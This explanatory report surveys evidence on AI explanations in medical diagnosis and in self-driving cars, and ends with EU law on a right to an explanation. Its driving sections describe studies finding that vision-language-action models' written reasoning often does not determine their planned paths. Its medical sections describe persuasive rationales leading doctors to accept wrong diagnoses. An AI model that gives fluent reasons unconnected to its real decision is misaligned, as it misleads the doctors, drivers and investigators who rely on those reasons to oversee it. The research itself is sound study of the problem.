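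The explanations in that trial marked areas of the X-ray. A later trial showed that doctors can also miss errors in written explanations, even though fluent text gives them more to examine. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes this trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. In one of six cases, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the information given to the physicians.

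The researchers had deliberately given half the physicians advice with errors like this in three of the six cases. These physicians averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given accurate advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

In an August 2026 study in *Radiology* by Song and colleagues, ten readers judged 100 chest scans and X-rays with suggestions from language models. High-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion but more likely to accept a wrong one, as AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 1.71, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 63 per cent. Readers who had more expertise were less likely to accept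 a wrong suggestion, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to 35 per cent.

In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a mass in a 50-year-old woman's chest wall was a synovial sarcoma. It described the mass persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five gave the right diagnosis after reading an excellent rationale for a fungal infection of the lung. The readers had no simple way to tell which rationale to believe, because each described its scan well.

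Song and colleagues measured the quality of the rationales instead of assigning good and bad ones at random. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for, and readers might have accepted it even without an argument. The link between rationale quality and error may therefore partly reflect how difficult the case was. The finding about expertise is more convincing than the one in dermatology, because this study measured whether readers accepted wrong suggestions, not whether they reached a right answer.

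### Good advice that doctors reject

When a model is fairly accurate, doctors can do more harm by ignoring its correct answers than by trusting its mistakes. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested this on head CT scans that might show bleeding in the skull. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees read the same 50 scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with both the prediction and marks on the scan. Unlike many studies, this one randomized the order of the sessions.

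The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases. Rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and clinicians tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. They did so less often when the scan was marked, particularly in difficult cases where there was a bleed.

This is good evidence for explanations, because under-reliance can occur only when clinicians receive advice, so the comparison must be with unexplained advice. The trial's odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis is less informative because it compares correct, explained advice with no AI, and so includes the benefit of the prediction itself. Clinicians did not read the scans significantly faster with correct, explained advice, perhaps because they spent time checking the marks.

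The finding that under-reliance is worse depends on how often the model is right. In 50 cases, a model with 80 per cent accuracy makes 40 right predictions and ten wrong ones. Suppose a doctor rejects 15 per cent of the right predictions and accepts half of the wrong ones. Under-reliance then causes six mistakes and over-reliance five, although the doctor is much more likely to err when the model is wrong. If the model were right only half the time and the doctor behaved the same way, under-reliance would cause about four mistakes and over-reliance more than 12.

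Other experiments also found doctors too reluctant to follow AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and a model both respond to the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The economists concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by AI.

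*Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, heart recordings and other material before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50 per cent, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

If explanations mainly make readers more willing to accept advice, they may help experts, such as radiologists, who reject too much of it, and harm lay people who already accept too much. However, Song and colleagues warn that expertise can also make readers stick to their first impression.

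The format also matters, because readers can check some explanations more easily than others. A radiologist can check a mark on a brain scan by looking there for blood, but a lay person can't reliably check a sentence about an irregular border. In the radiology cases, the written description gave doctors details to compare with the model's reasoning, whereas the skin doctors had only a photograph and a paragraph about it. This may be one reason text appeared more useful in radiology, but no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

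Dermatologists have also done slightly better when given reasons they could check. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 magnified images each, half of them melanomas. The explanations named established visual signs and showed where they were. The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. The 2.8-point gain is less than half an extra correct image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

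However, the dermatologists always saw the explained predictions second, on the same images, so some of the improvement could come from looking at a difficult mole twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, and earlier studies of radiologists support this. But dermatologists can get better at a task with practice even if they don't remember the images. A control group that saw plain predictions twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

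The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When dermatologists disagreed with a prediction shown without an explanation, their gaze paused on parts of the screen an average of 19.6 times, compared with 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. The dermatologists evidently examined disputed cases more closely, but explanations didn't reduce the effort. Eye movements can't show whether they were checking the model's reasons or looking for support for their own.

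### Should doctors commit themselves first?

Many researchers recommend that doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the skin experiment, people who saw the AI's advice first deferred to it more often. Among doctors who received text, the share who deferred rose by 19 percentage points. Among the public, the average rise was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Zewe reports that the researchers suggest programs should require users to enter their own hypothesis before showing them anything.

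However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group. People who saw the advice first also had to make their final decision with it hidden, while the others still had it on the screen, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of order.

Other trials have not found a clear benefit from having doctors form their own judgement first. Bihorac describes one by Everett and colleagues in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a language model. They scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier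 research in which suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis.

A doctor who settles on a diagnosis first and then types it into the program doesn't get an independent second opinion. In a further analysis of 58 exchanges from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's answer included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 per cent of the time when it hadn't. Like the planted hints in tests of written reasoning, a doctor's list can influence the answer, and the doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation. Giving the case to the doctor and the model separately avoids this.

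Order may matter more for learning than for immediate accuracy. Bihorac also reports a trial by Fan and colleagues with fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, while another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after losing access, 24.6 per cent of the students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9 per cent of those who had worked without AI. The result comes from a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students in the trial. It still suggests that a program can use information about a case to direct students' attention without giving them a conclusion to accept.

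### What doctors and patients like

The explanations people prefer aren't reliably the ones that help them decide better, although preferences are much easier to measure than decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment by Chanda's group, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but the increase in accuracy over plain predictions was not significant. By contrast, the radiologists who received GPT-4's advice rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats.

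Doctors and patients may also want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November 2026 study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals.

A patient would understandably like to hear what could have led to a different result, but would be just as satisfied if they mistook this counterfactual for treatment advice. A useful follow-up would ask patients what they intended to do after reading each explanation and have doctors judge whether those plans were sensible.

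### Showing how often the model is right

Doctors could instead see how well the model has done on similar patients. This is often closer to what they need to know, because whether they should follow its advice depends on how likely it is to be right.

An invented example shows how much explanations could help. A model correctly classifies 830 of 1,000 moles. It is right on 90 per cent of the 800 typical moles but only 55 per cent of the 200 unusual ones. A doctor is right on 70 per cent of each kind.

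| How the doctor decides | Typical moles right | Unusual moles right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses own judgement | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Always follows the model | 720 | 110 | 830 |
| Follows the model only on typical moles | 720 | 140 | 860 |

A doctor who knew the two success rates could reach 860 without learning anything about how the model works. The division between typical and unusual cases is realistic. Xu and colleagues found that their models tended to beat people when the signs of disease were subtle, but did poorly on atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the photograph.

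Most of the evidence for this approach is indirect. In the skin experiment, the plain prediction came with the model's confidence, a simple form of reliability information, and caused less over-reliance among the public than any of the explanations. But nobody saw a prediction without the confidence figure, so its separate effect is unknown. In Song and colleagues' study, readers made better use of suggestions when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). None of the experiments described here tested the approach directly by giving one group explanations and another the model's record on similar cases.

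A record also has practical limits. If the hospital has seen only 20 similar patients and the model was right about 11, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. That range is too wide for a doctor to judge whether to trust the model. Someone must also decide what counts as similar, and for a rare disease there may be hardly any cases. A record becomes outdated when the hospital buys a new scanner or updates the model, which is one reason Bihorac asks hospitals to keep tracking a tool's performance after they start using it.

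A model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have predicted their outcomes very accurately in the pneumonia records, and a doctor would have needed an explanation to see the danger of sending them home. A model's past accuracy is the better guide to how far to trust it in normal use, but an explanation may reveal that past results no longer apply to the decision at hand.

Doctors already build up their own informal record of how AI systems perform. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) analyses Dutch interviews with clinicians who experimented with AI systems in practice and developed a working knowledge of them. This knowledge can be valuable, but one doctor sees few of a model's mistakes and may never learn what happened to patients who went home. A hospital that collects outcomes for every patient can judge the model more reliably.

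### How different is a real clinic?

Almost all this evidence comes from people judging images or written cases. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) notes that very few studies have tested AI assistance in experts' real clinical decisions. In the skin experiment, doctors could not examine patients or ask about their medical history. The radiologists who received GPT-4's advice worked on cases from a published collection, on a single occasion, and the researchers did not measure the harm that the radiologists' mistakes might have caused.

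The mix of cases is also artificial. Half the images in both melanoma experiments showed cancer, whereas most moles that people bring to a clinic are harmless. If ten moles in 1,000 are melanomas, a model that correctly classifies 83 per cent of both melanomas and harmless moles will miss about two melanomas and raise about 168 false alarms. The value of an explanation in that clinic would depend largely on whether it helped doctors dismiss false alarms without also dismissing the rare cancers. An experiment with equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles can't measure this well, because participants soon learn to expect cancer in half the images.

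People may rely on advice differently when the consequences are real. A busy doctor might skip an explanation they would have read carefully in a study, or follow the AI because they fear blame for overruling it. They might also learn from its mistakes over several months, which a single-session study can't show. To test these effects, a hospital could randomly assign some wards to receive predictions with explanations and others to receive predictions alone, then compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and patients' health.

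Even less is known about patients. The members of the public in the skin experiment classified photographs of strangers' moles and had no reason to fear the answer. Someone worried about their own mole has to decide whether to see a doctor, not whether the mole is melanoma, and a persuasive written explanation that wrongly reassured them could delay treatment.

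## What do explanations do for people who ride in, supervise or investigate self-driving cars?

A self-driving car has to act at once, whereas a doctor who doubts a melanoma score can look at the mole again before deciding what to do. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a driving model that plans a path for roughly the next six seconds in 99 milliseconds, so it could make about ten plans a second. If a voice takes three seconds to read out a reason, the car may have replaced its plan 30 times in that time and, at 50 kilometres per hour, will have travelled about 42 metres.

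The model's output is an action, which the car usually takes without anyone approving it first. An explanation is therefore less useful at the moment of decision, but easier to test. If a model's explanation describes steering left and the car goes right, researchers can measure the distance between the described path and the actual one in metres.

The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the audience for explanations into end users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. A passenger with no controls can do little with an explanation during a manoeuvre, but may want one after a sudden stop. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car ready to take over, needs to know in advance when the car is likely to fail. An engineer can study a recording for days to find the faulty component. A crash investigator may have no witness.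 The survey cites such a case, posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone.

### Attention maps and sentences

Suppose a car slows for a red light. One explanation is a map of the parts of the camera image that counted most. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built such a map into the network that predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. The network divides each frame into 240 regions and turns each region into a list of numbers, xᵢ. It then gives each region a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on only the weighted sum:

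y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

A region with almost no weight can hardly affect the car, so this map is more closely tied to the car's action than a heat map computed afterwards. But a large weight doesn't prove that a region mattered. In earlier work, researchers filtered out highlighted areas that made no significant difference to the output, and the number of highlighted pixels fell by about 60 per cent.

Maps that highlight only a few regions are easier to read, but they reduce accuracy. When Kim and colleagues pushed the network moderately towards such maps, its average error in predicting acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. A stronger push raised the error to 5.02.

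The researchers also wanted sentences, such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They paid people who knew US driving rules to watch more than 77 hours of dashboard video, imagine they were driving instructors, and write down what each driver did and why. A second network learned to write similar sentences from the video and the first network's outputs. In one version, it had its own attention map, αʲ, and training penalised it for departing from the driving network's map, αᶜ:

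penalty = λ Σ αᶜ(log αᶜ − log αʲ)

The factor λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the driving network puts 0.8 of its weight on the traffic light and 0.2 on the car in front. The penalty is zero if the sentence network uses the same weights, 0.19λ if it splits its weight equally between the two, and 0.83λ if it puts 0.2 on the light and 0.8 on the car.

The penalty trains both networks to use the same parts of the picture, but it doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. The sentence network learned what an observer would write about a human driver, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are rationalisations. Shared attention can still help. In one clip, the driving network attended to the vehicle ahead, and the versions with aligned attention produced a sentence saying that the car in front was moving slowly, while a version without alignment produced one saying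 that the car was turning right.

Three judges rated the explanations for each of 250 clips. At least two judges accepted 66.0 per cent of the sentences from the version with the penalty, 64.0 per cent from the version without any alignment and 62.4 per cent from the version in which both networks shared one map. The 2-point difference between the first two is only five clips, which could easily be chance. The judges rated whether a sentence fitted the video, so they could accept one about a red light even if the network had slowed for another car.

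### Commentary from a separate model

*From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022) started with an advanced driving instructor who talked through his decisions while driving in London. He usually said what he had observed and then what he planned to do. He also described counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if he had tried to pass a bus.

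The researchers then trained a random forest to predict whether the car would stop, move on or change lanes. Its features were the traffic light, the road users in each lane and the car's next planned action, which people had labelled in the recordings. To explain a stop, the program takes the conditions that led to the prediction, selects the most important ones using SHAP values, and turns them into a sentence such as "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" means the car. For a counterfactual, the program finds a nearby branch of the tree that ends in another action and reverses the condition that separates the two branches. One counterfactual is that the car would have moved if the light had been green and the lane clear.

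This commentary accompanies the driving but does not explain a self-driving planner's decisions, because the forest learned from a human driver. The forest was right in 75 per cent of the test cases. In one case, it mistook a lane change for driving straight on and explained the wrong action. Engineers could make a forest a surrogate for a real planner by training it on that planner's decisions.

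Twenty people with UK driving experience rated explanations for 12 four-second videos. On average, 14 rated the explanation of a stop as correct, but only about two did so for a change to the right-hand lane. One explanation for a move to the left lane was that the car planned to move right afterwards. Neither these ratings nor those in the 2018 study measured whether an explanation helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

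### Named concepts in a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied prediction in a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) came from a collaboration between MIT and the self-driving company Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

A deep-learning planner turns sensor data into an internal summary of the surroundings, then chooses a path. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net, which sits between these steps and converts the summary into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use those scores to choose the path, which makes CW-Net a kind of concept bottleneck model. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled examples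 of driving scenes and designed it to imitate the decisions of existing planners. The driver sees the concepts on a display as the car moves.

Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent. Tomov, a Motional engineer who helped lead the research, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts.

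That is a good argument when the planner containing CW-Net is driving. If the original planner were driving and CW-Net only imitated it, the concepts would come from a surrogate and could be wrong about the original. Even in the combined planner, a score may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, like the melanoma program's score for an irregular border. The preprint also reports weak precision (the share of displayed concepts that are actually in the scene), so a driver can't treat the display as a reliable list of what is on the road.

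Kenny and colleagues tested the car in three situations on a closed course with a safety driver. In one, it repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers took the cone away, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. An engineer learned where to look for the fault from this explanation of the planner's behavior, but a passenger might have looked for a vehicle that didn't exist.

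In another test, the car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. CW-Net's display indicated that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system braked when the car got too close. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Without it, the driver would have had good reason to trust the planner more after several successful stops.

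The mistake was understandable. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain what self-driving cars do, and "it stopped to protect the cyclist" is the kind of explanation their title describes. That explanation was right about the emergency system but wrong about the planner. A display that explains only the planner can therefore mislead people about the whole car unless it also shows which system applied the brakes.

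These cases are good evidence that concepts can correct a driver's beliefs, because follow-up analysis confirmed what the display suggested about the cyclist. They can't show how often this happens, because they are only three chosen situations. The planner was also an experimental version with known gaps, so there were more misunderstandings to correct than there might be in a finished product.

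The preprint also reports an online study with 120 people. According to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict the car's behavior in online studies that used real situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. But people at a computer can give the display their full attention, unlike a safety driver, who also has to watch the road.

### Time, trust and attention

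The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. Researchers still have to show that the information arrives early enough for a driver to intervene reliably. In the cone and cyclist tests, the car repeatedly made the same kind of stop, so the driver could apply what they learned from one stop to the next, which is not possible with a hazard that appears only once.

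A display could also make supervision worse if it raises trust without improving prediction. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. The study examined how attention shifts when drivers hand over control and take it back, and did not test explanations. Still, the finding is a reason to worry that a fluent spoken explanation could reassure a driver when the planner has failed to account for a cyclist.

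More trust is therefore a poor goal for an explanation. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the car can do. The cyclist test succeeded because the driver trusted the planner less afterwards. A trial in traffic would need the same comparisons as a medical one, and would also need to measure how soon drivers take over and how much of the time they watch the road.

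### Driving models that write a reason first

Newer driving models put an explanation into words before they plan the path. Researchers call them vision-language-action models, because they take in camera images and produce both text and driving commands. Alpamayo-R1 works through a sequence:

[camera images, recent motion, reason, path]

The model computes each part of its output from everything before that part. At a red light, it might write that the car should stop because the light is red, then generate a path in which the car stops. As with other chains of thought, the path can depend on the sentence or directly on the images.

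NVIDIA designed its training data to stop human annotators from explaining a driver's decision by something that hadn't happened yet. Annotators first watch two seconds of a drive and list everything that might affect the driver's decision. They then watch the next six seconds, identify what the driver did, and write a reason using the items on their list, along with any relevant route instructions or traffic rules. People checked about a tenth of the data, and a program labelled the rest. The sentences are still an observer's account of another person's driving, as they were in 2018.

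According to NVIDIA, the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than one trained only to produce paths, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation. Further training that rewarded the model for matching its text to its actions made the two 37 per cent more consistent. These results don't prove that the model's written reasons affect the path it plans, because learning to write reasons may improve how the network processes a scene even if the planner later ignores them.

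Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained models with different kinds of information left out. Removing the car's motion and navigation data made the driving plans much worse, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) also found that removing the text before the model produced its actions had only a slight effect. When the researchers made the text increasingly random, until it was nonsense, the match between words and actions deteriorated much more than the driving did. In one model, OneVL, the visible text cannot influence the action, because the model derives the action from hidden steps that it computes before the text.

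Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that Song and colleagues compared separately trained models, which can't show whether one finished model's path depends on what it writes. They instead edited the reasoning of four finished models and had each model plan again from the same images. Any change in wording might shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

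effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. Suppose that changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" shifts the path by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase shifts it by 0.1. The effect of the change in meaning is then 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives average effects in metres:

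| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision to a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision using a template | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
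| Blank the cameras (no subtraction) | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The figures for ORION come from a different set of drives. For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text generally moves the path more than changing its meaning does, so these models seem to need some text in that position but make little use of its content. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to content, but rewriting its decision moves the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras.

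Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly connected, but the edits alone don't establish this for Alpamayo-1.5. If the cameras show a truck on the left, a safe car should ignore a false instruction to move left, much as a medical model should use the patient's record to correct an error in its reasoning. Blanking the cameras is also such a drastic change that a smaller effect could still matter on the road.

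With unedited sentences, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side given in its sentence in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121, so both did about as well as a coin toss. AutoVLA's path matched its sentence in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of drives and 66 of 74 on another.

The test may underrate the Alpamayo models because it uses only the end of the path. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary movement to give an obstacle more room. A car could nudge right, pass a parked truck and be back in the middle of its lane when the six seconds end. On a road that bends left, it could finish to the left of where it started. Measuring the largest sideways movement within the lane would better test whether the car did what the sentence described.

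AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove that its sentences determine its actions. Its path hardly changed when researchers changed the meaning of the text. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could lead it to produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. A passenger would find the sentence a good guide to where the car was going, but an engineer couldn't rely on it to find out why.

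Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object a model had cited, then ran the model again. The model never reasoned as if the object were still there, but its path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

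*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that understand the causes in a scene also drive better. Its questions distinguish things that affect the car now from things that soon could and things that are only visible. For example, a green light is an active cause of the car moving on, a pedestrian by the crosswalk would become one by stepping into the road, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant.

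Across 13 models, the share of questions a model answered correctly had almost no correlation with the error in its planned path (r = −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 had the fourth-smallest path error but answered only 36.9 per cent of the questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 45.8 per cent. Formatting may explain part of that low score, because the researchers counted any answer their program couldn't read as wrong. Comparing models also can't show whether a model's reasoning influences its own path. When Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning, its path didn't change, but they tried this on only one scene. The edits by Manalu and colleagues covered hundreds of scenes and are better evidence that the text has some influence.

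### Reconstructing what happened

A crash investigator has more time than a driver but depends on what the car recorded. The car in the Tempe crash could record labels and predicted paths because its software had separate stages for recognising objects, predicting their movement and planning. A model that uses one network to go from camera images to a path doesn't have to produce such labels. Its log might contain the images, the car's speed and position, the planned path and perhaps a sentence of explanation.

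An investigator has to test the model's sentence rather than treat it as the missing label. The editing experiments suggest that the model could have written about a pedestrian without using the pedestrian to plan its path. The sentence is still worth keeping as a record of what the model produced.

The most direct test is to rerun the model on the recorded event. This is possible only if the recorder stored everything the model received, including the camera frames, recent motion and navigation instructions, and the company kept the exact software version. If the model uses random numbers to generate a path, the investigator needs those too, or has to repeat the run many times. Manalu and colleagues compared original and altered runs with the same random seed so that chance differences wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the change.

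If the rerun reproduces the car's plan, the investigator can change one thing at a time. Suppose a car hit a pedestrian without braking. If erasing the pedestrian from the images leaves the planned path unchanged, the pedestrian had no effect on the plan. This test wouldn't show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them without that changing the plan. A record of named concepts, such as CW-Net's scores, could help distinguish these two cases, though a low score might also be the concept detector's mistake.

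Editing the images takes care, because the model might respond to traces of an erased object. For Alpamayo-1.5, Manalu and colleagues outlined 157 objects in 1,332 frames, and people checked and corrected the outlines. The researchers compared three programs for erasing objects and chose the one that five people rated highest, at an average of 4.61 out of 5. It was also the only one that could remove shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

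Rerunning the planner may still leave out the component that controlled the car. If Motional's test car had recorded only the planner's output and the final braking, an investigator could have wrongly concluded that the planner stopped the car for the cyclist. The log has to show which system issued each command and when, and whether a person took over.

Investigators could ask a general-purpose AI model to search the recordings for causes, but they would have to check its work. Chembu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the causes of a car's behavior in ordinary driving scenes, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the 3,189 results. Most corrections changed whether something counted as a cause, and the most common one reclassified a supposed cause as irrelevant.

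The reviewers counted an object as an active cause if its absence during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. That window suits routine driving but can be too short to explain a crash. In the Tempe crash, the system was already mislabelling the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact.

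## What explanation of a single decision does the law require?

European Union law provides the clearest legal right to an explanation of a single prediction, but only when a computer decides without a person. Doctors formally make most medical decisions, so this right often won't cover a patient who wants to know why a model rated them as low risk. The EU's AI Act contains a second right that could help some of these patients, but nobody can use it as of December 2026. American law gives software makers a reason to show doctors the basis of a recommendation, but it gives patients no right to see it. Vehicle rules mostly concern data.

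Suppose a hospital runs the toy pneumonia model on everyone who arrives at its emergency department, and recommends admission at a risk of 30 per cent or more. A 70-year-old with asthma has low blood pressure, but a nurse enters a normal reading by mistake. The model gives a risk of 11 per cent instead of 46 per cent and ranks the patient as low risk. A doctor sees the ranking and discharges the patient, who becomes seriously ill at home. To find the mistake, the patient needs to know what blood pressure reading the model used and that a low reading would have changed its result.

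### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation can base such a decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and must have safeguards in place.

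When an organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself.

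The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good.

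An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated in the same way over a full year, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice decided that she was entitled to something simpler, a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the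 case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data was used and how.

If the hospital's program had discharged the patient by itself, the hospital could probably have met this standard in two sentences: "The program used your age, your blood pressure and your asthma. With low blood pressure, your risk would have been 46 per cent and the program would have recommended admission." A patient who remembered a low reading would see that the program had used the wrong blood pressure.

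The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. The court didn't say how closely an approximate explanation, such as a LIME formula, has to match the model. A counterfactual is safer for the hospital because it is easy to check.

A data protection authority or a court may do the checking instead of the patient. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A hospital therefore can't refuse to explain an automated decision just because the model's seller wants to keep the formula secret.

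### When a doctor signs the discharge

In the example, a doctor discharged the patient, so the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most medical AI falls outside Article 22 for this reason. She calls it a paradox that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may weaken their claim to an explanation.

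The patient might get round this by arguing that the doctor drew strongly on the ranking. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The patient's argument would be good if the hospital's records showed that doctors discharged every low-risk patient within seconds, but much weaker if the doctor had examined the patient and reached their own view. A court might also treat doctors differently because the ruling concerned lenders, who have no professional duty to judge each case for themselves.

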